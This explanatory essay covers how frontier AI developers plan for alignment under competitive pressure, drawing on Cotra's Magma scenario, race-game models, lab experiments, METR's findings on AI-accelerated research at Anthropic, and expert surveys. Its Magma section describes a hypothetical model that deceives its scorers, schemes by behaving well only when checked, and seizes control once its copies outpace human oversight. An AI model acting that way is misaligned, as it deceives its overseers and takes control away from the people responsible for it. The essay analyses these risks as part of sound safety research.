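# How AI developers plan for alignment when competitors are close behind

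## The problem an AI developer has to plan for

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time, do not know how hard it will be to align their next, stronger model. Their competitors are only months behind and catch up while a developer spends time finding out. Planning for alignment means deciding in advance what to do given both this uncertainty and the competition.

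The definition includes "when nobody is checking" because inspection can miss bad work. A cleaner who dusts only the shelves the owner looks at will pass every inspection and leave the rest of the house dirty. Developers train models largely by inspection. People or automatic tests score what the model produces, and the training process adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. A good score is some evidence of alignment, but a model that behaves well only when checked could get the same score.

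Scheming is a worse case, in which a model hides its own aims and behaves well to keep its chance of pursuing them later. A new employee who plans to copy the customer list and start a rival firm might likewise work impeccably until someone gives her the password. Her employer can learn almost nothing about her honesty from her spotless probation record, because an honest employee would have the same one.

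A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the capability the developer has now. A developer with a two-month lead can pause for safety work and stay ahead if the pause lasts less than two months. The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that comes with making a system safe, which a rival can avoid by skipping that work.

### Magma and its model

Much of the writing on this problem uses the same imaginary company, Magma, which Ajeya Cotra named in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Magma is about to train a model, "Alex", that can do scientific research on its own. This would make Alex transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different world through an explosion of science and technology. Magma trains Alex with human feedback on many kinds of task, from programming to writing novels,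 and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards whatever earns higher scores.

Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that its training method is good enough to produce one, and that it takes only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover by its AI. If all three assumptions hold, she argues, humanity is more likely than not to lose control to misaligned AI.

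In Cotra's argument, training makes Alex a capable planner that understands its own situation well, including how people train and score it. The people who score it make systematic mistakes, so on some tasks deceiving them scores higher than honesty. Alex understands this, and training pushes it towards high scores, so it will deceive people on those tasks and look safe on all the others. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", and scheming is the version in which the model plays along for the sake of a later goal. Once many copies of Alex are running research faster than people can follow, seizing control serves almost any aim better than cooperating, whether that aim is reward or something else. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, the penalty may only teach Alex to be more patient.

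This argument is conditional. Cotra says explicitly that she assumes racing and minimal precautions to show what happens if nobody makes a special effort, not because she believes in them. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky then relaxed these assumptions. In his version, Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a competitor deploying a similar, less safe one. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, used the same company to work out what a developer would do with the methods it has. His Magma also has some slack, but it is under pressure to use its model, because if it doesn't, there is a large risk that somebody else's AI causes a catastrophe.

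### Inaction risk and accident risk

Magma therefore faces two risks. Inaction risk is the danger from other developers' AI if Magma holds back. Accident risk, which Karnofsky calls "action risk", is the danger from Magma's own AI if Magma goes ahead. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) compares the developers to racers who each want to be in front, on ground where one mine could endanger all of them.

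Magma cannot solve this problem by never using the AI. Its rivals would keep to the same schedule, and Magma would lose the help a powerful model could offer in the time left: speeding up alignment research, finding security holes before a hostile system does, or building tools that governments could use to enforce an agreement on AI. Using the AI as fully as possible also fails, because it gives the most power and opportunities to a model whose good behaviour Magma cannot vouch for.

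Most of the realistic options lie in between and are matters of degree. Magma can run a weaker model and accept that the same work will take more resources. It can train a model to imitate human answers instead of rewarding whatever answers people like, which makes the model less capable but also weakens its incentive to mislead. It can check important decisions more closely and keep the model out of jobs where one bad action would be disastrous. Each of these is an alignment tax, and Magma's lead limits how much of it the company can accept.

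Whether Magma should deploy now or wait can depend on how likely a rival is to deploy first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that deploying today carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and that six more months of safety work would cut that to 10%. Suppose also that a rival has a 25% chance of deploying first in those six months, with a system that carries a 30% chance of catastrophe. Waiting then adds 7.5% of inaction risk, and the total is 1 − (0.925 × 0.90), or about 17%, so Magma should wait. If only the rival's chance of deploying first changes, to 50%, the total becomes 1 − (0.85 × 0.90), or 23.5%, and waiting is more dangerous than deploying today.

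That sum favours deploying quickly in one respect, because it assumes that the rival's system stops being a danger once Magma has deployed. This is true only if Magma uses its model for defence and the defence succeeds. If Magma deploys first and only sells subscriptions, it takes on the accident risk and leaves most of the inaction risk in place.

The argument from inaction risk is also awkward because every developer can make it about every other. It holds only if rivals are both close behind and less careful, and a company is a poor judge of whether its rivals are less careful. Karnofsky himself warns that whoever is deciding will tend to believe the world is better off if they go first. Where the leading companies are about equally cautious, much of the inaction risk comes from the pressure they put on one another, and an agreement between them could remove a good part of it.

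### Nearcasting

The Magma scenario is an example of nearcasting, a method Karnofsky proposed in *AI strategy nearcasting* (August 2022). Nearcasting means working out what people should do about transformative AI if it arrives soon, in a world much like today's. He took the word from "nowcasting", which means estimating who would win an election if it were held today. This is easier than predicting the result of the actual election.

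Karnofsky specified a scenario because it was hard to recommend anything without one. An action that helps on one theory of the future does harm on another. For example, a careful company should hurry if the main danger is a careless rival, but not if the main danger is its own model. Arguing about an unspecified decade doesn't settle which danger is the main one. In his scenario, Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. It would use the methods of the time, in which a model learns by trial and error and nobody can say much about what goes on inside it. Science and the economy otherwise run more or less as usual.

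He gave three arguments for nearcasting. First, a nearcast provides a starting point for asking how the real future will differ. Second, if its assumptions hold, people will have the least time to react, so thinking ahead is most useful in that case. Third, repeating the exercise every few years shows how the conclusions change, which he thought was a poor way of learning but better than none. He expected any nearcast to look silly in places afterwards. He thought his own was most likely to be wrong in assuming that an ordinary world would reach transformative AI within a year, a more abrupt transition than he expected.

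The method leaves out a good deal. No state intervenes in the basic scenario, and when Karnofsky later added an imaginary international agency that could monitor AI projects and call on governments to stop dangerous ones, Magma had many more sensible options. Magma also gets at most two years, while Shlegeris has said that he would feel substantially safer if developers spread the automation of research over a decade instead of a year. The nearcast covers only one kind of AI. A plan built around supervising a trial-and-error learner would be a poor fit if transformative AI came from a technique whose workings people could read, or one that jumped far past human ability overnight. A developer that follows a plan derived from a nearcast should still look for a way out of the bad circumstances it assumes.

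### Three things called a plan

A developer's "plan" can mean what it ought to do, what it says it will do, or what it will probably do. People arguing about alignment plans often misunderstand each other because one means what the developer ought to do and the other means what it will probably do.

Shlegeris's work shows how far what a developer should do can be from what it will do. He deliberately mixed recommendation and prediction because he thought much of what a developer should do would look obvious when the time came. He later regretted his tone. If companies followed the kind of plan he had described and deployed transformative AI within ten years, he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 10 to 20 percent, and he called it unacceptable for them to impose such a risk on the world. Yet he still thought something even riskier was likely to happen. The plan therefore fell short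 of what developers ought to do but was probably better than what they would do. It also assumed that the company would handle its alignment problems sensibly, which was one of the assumptions he felt least comfortable with.

The stated plan is the only one of the three that a company publishes, and outsiders can compare it with what happens. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, did this in November 2026 for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had by then already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, made a stronger claim, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*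 (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors). She said that Anthropic seems to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. A threshold gives little protection while the company and informed outsiders can disagree about whether the company has crossed it.

Any plan has to settle the same decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The developer has to judge how much its competitors actually constrain it and how hard alignment is likely to be. It then chooses the technical methods it would use if it had to start now, and looks for where they would fail. It divides staff, computing power and time between safety and everything else. It decides how much of the alignment work AI systems may do themselves, and when, if ever, people should hand that work over to them. It decides in advance how it will respond to warning signs. Finally,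 it decides under what conditions it would slow down, for how long, and whether it would do so alone or with others.

### Why the deadline feels close in late 2026

Cotra often imagined her story taking place in the late 2020s, but she thought progress would probably be slower, with developers training models continuously over many years and no clear line between deploying one model and training the next. To keep the story simple, she also assumed that research would still be moving at about its ordinary speed when Alex arrived.

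That last assumption no longer holds for at least one developer. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published the results on 5 November 2026. Its central estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, is that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Human researchers were still in charge and mostly used the models as assistants. Staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so the measured 1.9 is the better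 number for planning against a deadline. The result surprised well-informed people such as Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris and had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). This is Anthropic's own count, and its significance depends heavily on what "leads" means. OpenAI, its main rival, aims to have an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028. That target would leave developers about sixteen months to prepare.

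None of this shows that transformative AI is a year away, and the question is becoming harder to answer as it becomes more urgent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which draws on METR's tests of public models, concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. The best evidence from inside a company is mostly unavailable to the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that the assessors found most informative for their conclusions about risk.

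Competition was part of the reason for the redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for anyone else to check.

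## How competition affects a developer's choices on safety

Anthropic feared that its rivals would speed up if they learned more. Researchers were modelling this kind of reaction long before there were frontier developers to observe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

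### Racing to the precipice

Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions count. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, differences in skill usually decide who wins, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

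Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%.

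If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ. Its expected payoff would be s − Δ from overtaking and s(1 − e) from letting the leader win, where e is the share of the payoff it loses when the leader wins. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, the highest level that gives the second team no reason to overtake.

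With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally raise the risk. Surprisingly, more knowledge about capabilities generally does too. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skimp on safety, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, full openness about capabilities can be safer than each team knowing only its own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

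Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and sometimes keeping capabilities secret, though they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Frontier developers learn a lot about each other from every model release, so they are probably nearest to the right-hand column. Enmity looks easiest for them to change. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways to reduce it, such as testing each other's models and sharing incident reports, and argues that fear of antitrust law may deter companies from cooperating even where the law would allow it.

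The percentages mean little because the model assumes a single race with one finish. Real developers release new AI systems every few months, and a company in third place can also cause a disaster.

### A game that changes with the danger

Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of a disaster, so their model can't show what happens when companies come to think a disaster would be much worse. A simpler game, with invented numbers, can show this. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. A careful winner's AI causes a disaster 5% of the time, and a hasty winner's AI does so 25% of the time. Firms that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a hasty firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. If there is a disaster, the prize is wiped out and each firm loses L, whichever of them caused it.

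If both firms are careful and L is 50, each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5 from the prize and loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 to disasters, which leaves 45. The same sum for the other cases, and for larger values of L, gives these payoffs to a firm:

| Its choice and its rival's | L = 50 | L = 200 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 45 | 37.5 | 22.5 |
| Hasty, rival careful | 49.5 | 18 | −45 |
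| Careful, rival hasty | 8.5 | −23 | −86 |
| Hasty, rival hasty | 25 | −12.5 | −87.5 |

At L = 50, the two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does, so both are hasty and get 25 each. They would have got 45 each if neither had been hasty.

When L is between about 78 and 462, each firm's best choice is to match its rival, so "all careful" and "all hasty" are both stable. At L = 200, two hasty firms each expect to lose 12.5, but a firm that became careful alone would expect to lose 23. When L is above about 462, being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does. Even against a hasty rival, a careful firm lowers the chance of disaster from 25% to 21%, and that reduction is then worth more than the better chance at the prize it would have if it were hasty.

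Nobody has observed L, so each firm acts on its own estimate, and these estimates determine which game the firms are playing. If one firm believes L is 50 and the other believes it is 200, the first will be hasty, and the second, knowing this, does best to be hasty too. The less worried firm therefore determines how careful both are, unless the other puts L above 462. A worried developer may gain more by persuading a sceptical rival of the danger than by refining its own estimate.

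In the middle range, a firm's best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. At L = 100, being careful is better only if the firm thinks its rival is less than 19% likely to be hasty. At L = 200, that threshold rises to 65%. So information about a rival's intentions can help, even though information about its capability does harm in Armstrong's model.

### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a game where pairs of participants played as companies in a technology race. Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, 340 completed the experiment. The rules build on *To regulate or not* (2019), a model in which firms that skip safety work save its cost and move faster.

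In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round. If both players made the same choice, each earned 2 units for Unsafe or 1 for Safe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split them. A winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

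Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected less Unsafe play at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both (a standardised difference, Cohen's d, of −0.03). They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. In the 10% treatment, which they added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small-to-moderate difference from the other two treatments (d of 0.32 to 0.34).

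The size of the prize may explain part of this. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and ends with 59 units. A player who goes Unsafe just once wins outright and has a higher expected payoff in every treatment. Even in the 90% treatment, the setback risk is only 10%, so the expected payoff is about 99 units.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just done so. The effect in the paper's title is much less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.11) when the player's first-round choice was left out of the model. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect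 was slightly in the opposite direction. These findings all come from exploratory analyses. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect of the rival's last move was less than half as large and just missed significance (p = 0.057).

This is thin evidence about companies. The players were individuals doing a task of about twenty minutes for a few pounds, with no regulator, customers or reputation to consider. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas the feared AI disaster would hurt everybody. Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play competition caused. The finding most likely to carry over is that people tend to copy a rival's shortcut, which is also the best reply in the middle range of the game above. If companies do the same, a shortcut is more dangerous when rivals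 can see it.

### The "suicide region"

In the worked game, a large enough loss from catastrophe (L) stops the race to be hasty. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, no catastrophe is large enough to stop it.

Tan's model has two players, whom he thinks of mainly as states. Deploying the AI costs I. With probability π it works and is worth V to whoever deployed first, and otherwise it causes a catastrophe in which each player loses D. If the second player gets none of V, the leader expects πV − (1 − π)D − I and the follower expects −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so leading is better than following whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. The leader expects to gain from deploying only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because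 a player there deploys while expecting to lose by it.

For example, if I is 10, π is 80% and D is 100, leading beats following once V passes 12.5, but deployment doesn't break even until V reaches 37.5. At V = 30, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower expects to lose 20, so both try to lead. Raising D to 1,000 moves the break-even point to 262.5 but leaves the 12.5 threshold unchanged, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

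The result depends on what happens to a player who waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival then deploys at once, with a system just as likely to fail. Tan doesn't include the option of both waiting, although at V = 30 that would give each player 0, which is better than losing 6 or 20. He defends this by saying that he is describing a race already in progress, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. He contrasts it with Abraham, Kavner and Moon's model of the decision before the race starts. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first, much as in the middle range of the worked game.

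A developer therefore has to ask whether its own restraint changes the total chance of disaster. If a rival would release an equally dangerous system the next day, restraint doesn't change that chance, and Tan's argument holds. But if waiting allows even a few more months of safety research before anyone deploys, D no longer cancels out, because π rises with research time in Tan's own model.

Whether a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race depends on the same question. Tan says it would not, but in the worked game, a disaster that convinced both firms that L is 500 rather than 50 would make both careful.

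Tan is also cautious about monitoring. A leader with proof that its rivals are far behind could take its time, but a rival that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

### Less time for safety research

Racing can also slow AI safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue this about states, chiefly the United States, racing to build AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. Most of their argument also applies to companies.

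In a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer has a capability frontier, the level its AI has reached, and a safety range, the level the developer can handle safely. The developer uses risk evaluation to find out where both are. If the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to hold back, which a racing developer can't do. Much of safety research consists of evaluation, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden objectives, and its results are of little use to a company that will go ahead regardless.

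They also argue that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study and work with each generation of AI before a stronger one arrives. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, a gain in capability that used to take a year takes a little over six months. Competition also gives companies a reason to move people and computing power from safety to capability.

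Defenders of racing reply that alignment researchers need powerful models to study and to do some of the work, so slower AI progress means slower safety progress. Nobody can study a model before it exists, but a slower developer eventually gets the same models and has longer to work with each one. The argument that slowing down gives developers more time for safety would fail if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, because developers could then do a year's worth of safety work in six months. AI may speed up coding and experiments that much, but it is unlikely to do the same for legislation and public debate, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect to stay slow.

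After these and other arguments, they score the outcomes roughly as 3 for each side if neither races, 1 for each if both do, and 3 for the racer and 0 for the other if only one does. With these scores, a side no longer gains by racing if the other doesn't, but racing is still the best reply to a side that races. They take no position on whether to race against an opponent who is certain to race, but they say that no opponent is certain to and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

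The strength of the case for racing depends on the competitor. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, although talk of a race has taken hold in the United States. It is harder to say the same of the leading companies, which compete openly for customers and staff.

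### Whether safety can pay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that taking care over safety can bring a company commercial rewards as well as a lower chance of disaster, and that a company can use those rewards to start a "race to the top". In an account quoted by thezvi, Amodei says that when a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

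The worked game can be used to test how large such rewards would have to be. When L = 50, a developer does better by rushing, whatever its rival does.

If customers pay more for a careful firm's product, a premium of about 10% is enough to keep two careful firms careful. But a careful firm facing a hasty rival would need a premium of about 87%, because it wins only a fifth of the time and so rarely collects it. Customers can therefore help preserve careful behaviour, but they would struggle to restore it after a rival has abandoned it. The premium also depends on customers being able to tell which firm is careful.

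Recruitment can do more, because good researchers make a careful firm faster. If they cut a hasty rival's chance of beating a careful firm from 80% to 73%, neither of two careful firms gains by becoming hasty. Below 64%, a firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. These shifts are modest, which makes recruitment the most promising part of Amodei's argument. It still requires that enough of the best researchers care about safety and can judge it from outside. thezvi points out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices attracted them, which could mislead companies that hear the praise.

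Liability makes the firm that caused a disaster pay extra. In the game, a payment of 26 keeps two careful firms careful, and a payment of about 143 makes care the best choice in every case. The larger payment is much smaller than the increase in L that would have the same effect (from 50 to 462), because a rival does not share the payment. But it is more than the whole prize, and a bankrupt company can't pay it.

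Tan reaches a similar conclusion. Liability would have to be twice D to make a player wait as long as a planner who counted everyone's losses, and he concedes that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe. No court would survive such a catastrophe either, so he wants developers to put up money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. He would combine this with sharing the prize. In the example with I = 10 and D = 100, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the prize would also make players wait as long as the planner would. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* examines profit-sharing using Armstrong and colleagues' model. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but does not think it is enough without regulation, and thezvi agrees.

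### Whether a careful leader helps

A developer can also defend taking part in the race by citing inaction risk, arguing that somebody will win and it had better be somebody careful. Amodei says this is different from the race to the top, which is about setting an example, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. thezvi replies that Anthropic is doing both, and that its pursuit of superintelligence encourages others to pursue it too. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

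In the worked game, a hasty firm without a competitor causes a disaster 25% of the time. If a careful firm enters and stays careful, the risk falls to 21%. But if the first firm would have been careful alone and competition makes it hasty, the risk rises from 5% to 21%. Entering therefore reduces the risk only if the chance of provoking haste in this way is below 20%. If the first firm would have been hasty anyway and the newcomer becomes hasty to keep up, the risk stays at 25%.

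Tan shows how developers can speed up a race because each believes it is the more careful one. Suppose, in his example with I = 10 and D = 100, that a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%. It would then rather lead than follow even if the AI is worth nothing, and the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more strongly it prefers to lead. Two rivals can each reason this way about the other, but at least one of them must be wrong. Tan says Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have each justified their companies' pace by claiming to be the safer developer.

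The claim is more believable from a company that gives up some of its lead for safety. Amodei says that Anthropic has done this many times, losing revenue or some of its commercial lead. thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not. Amodei also promises that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer build AI safely. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would notice this in time.

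## How hard alignment is expected to be: experts and the public

A company that promises to stop when it can no longer build AI safely needs some idea of how hard alignment is, or it won't know what to watch for. If alignment is easy, the precautions that developers skip to keep up with competitors don't matter much, but if nobody can do it, winning the race helps no one. Developers can't measure the difficulty directly because the systems they worry about don't exist yet, so every plan relies on a guess about how hard alignment will be.

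### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard alignment could be. In the optimistic scenario, methods that existed in 2023, such as training on human feedback, are largely enough to align very advanced AI. In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, alignment is essentially unsolvable, because people can't control or dictate values to a system more capable than they are.

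Each scenario calls for a different plan. In the optimistic one, a heavy alignment tax is mostly waste, and the company should worry more about how people use its AI. In the intermediate one, the outcome depends on how much safety work is done and how well. In the pessimistic one, the company is most useful if it collects evidence that safety methods don't work and persuades everyone, including itself, to stop development.

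Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope defend something close to the optimistic scenario in *AI is easy to control* (2023), which puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. Their main reason is that developers have far more access to a neural network than an employer has to an employee. Developers can change every connection in it, run it on thousands of invented situations and choose what it learns from. Training adjusts all the connections to improve the score, so it should break up any machinery devoted to a secret plot, because that machinery doesn't improve the score. This argument is good against a plot that doesn't help the score, but weaker against Cotra's Alex, because Alex earns high scores partly by deceiving people and training would strengthen the machinery for deception.

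Other sceptics doubt that the danger will arrive soon. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that some systems can already propose and test improvements to themselves, but says this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. If he is right, developers have more time to work on alignment, though it is no easier to solve.

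Shlegeris's view fits the intermediate scenario. He expects the developers of a powerful model to have other AI systems helping them check its work, so they would know much, but not all, of what the model knows. He isn't sure whether the remaining gap is large enough to be fatal. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that today's models look fairly well aligned because developers haven't yet met the hard cases, such as supervising systems smarter than their supervisors.

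Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think present methods can't achieve alignment. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the claim in its title, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives their reasons. They argue that human ability is not an upper limit for AI, and that a system able to rewrite itself may no longer act on the goals its developers specified. Developers also grow neural networks instead of designing them, so engineers can't inspect a network's plan. Their claim is slightly weaker than Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, since some other method might still work, but a developer that had to start now would be in the same position.

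Developers can see and change every number in a neural network but mostly can't tell what the numbers mean. Belrose and Pope think being able to change the numbers is enough for alignment, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it is of little use without understanding them. Progress in interpreting a network's internals would therefore be more relevant to this dispute than another model behaving well in tests.

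Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about which scenario is true. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose a developer thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Its new model passes a safety test that models pass 95% of the time if alignment is easy and 80% of the time if it is hard, in which case some of them pass by scheming. With these invented numbers, the pass raises the probability that alignment is easy only from 50% to 54%.

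### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* is the most direct evidence of how hard the wider field thinks alignment is. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, offered $50 to each researcher who had published at six leading conferences and journals the year before to take the survey. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw only some of the questions.

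Before answering the questions on alignment, participants read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that a system's goals may not match human values, which are hard to define, so its owners may get exactly what they asked for but not what they wanted. He also argues that a capable enough system will try to keep running and acquire resources to finish its task. AI Impacts then asked whether this argument "points at an important problem". Of 1,322 participants, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, 32% called it moderately important, and 14% thought it unimportant or not a real problem.

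AI Impacts also asked how hard the alignment problem is "compared to other problems in AI". Of 1,274 researchers, 57% said harder or much harder, 30% said as hard and 13% said easier or much easier. These answers measure only relative difficulty, so somebody who expects the field to solve all its hard problems within a decade could answer "much harder" and still believe in the optimistic scenario. Although most respondents thought the problem harder than others, only 31% thought work on it today more valuable than work on other AI problems, and 30% thought it less valuable.

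The questions on extinction are better known but less useful to a planner for judging difficulty. AI Impacts gave three versions to different people. One group gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was also 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, but it was 10% when the question named human inability to control AI as the cause. Loss of control is only one way AI could bring about that outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. The median was probably higher because people find a disaster easier to believe in when they are told how it would happen.

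Even an honest answer to these questions combines several beliefs. Suppose one researcher thinks AI powerful enough to threaten humanity is 90% likely to be built and, if built, has an 11% chance of going catastrophically wrong. Another thinks such AI is only 20% likely to be built but would have a 50% chance of going catastrophically wrong. Both will report a risk of about 10%, although the second thinks alignment is much harder.

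In September 2026 AI Impacts published another edition of its survey, with answers it collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers, got 2,052 responses (10%), and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general extinction question, the median rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is the better guide to how much views changed, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Across all three wordings, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

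Researchers were less worried in earlier surveys, although the questions differed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" result from human-level AI was 2%. The median answer to a very similar question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 5%.

Many AI researchers expect good outcomes but also fear terrible ones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

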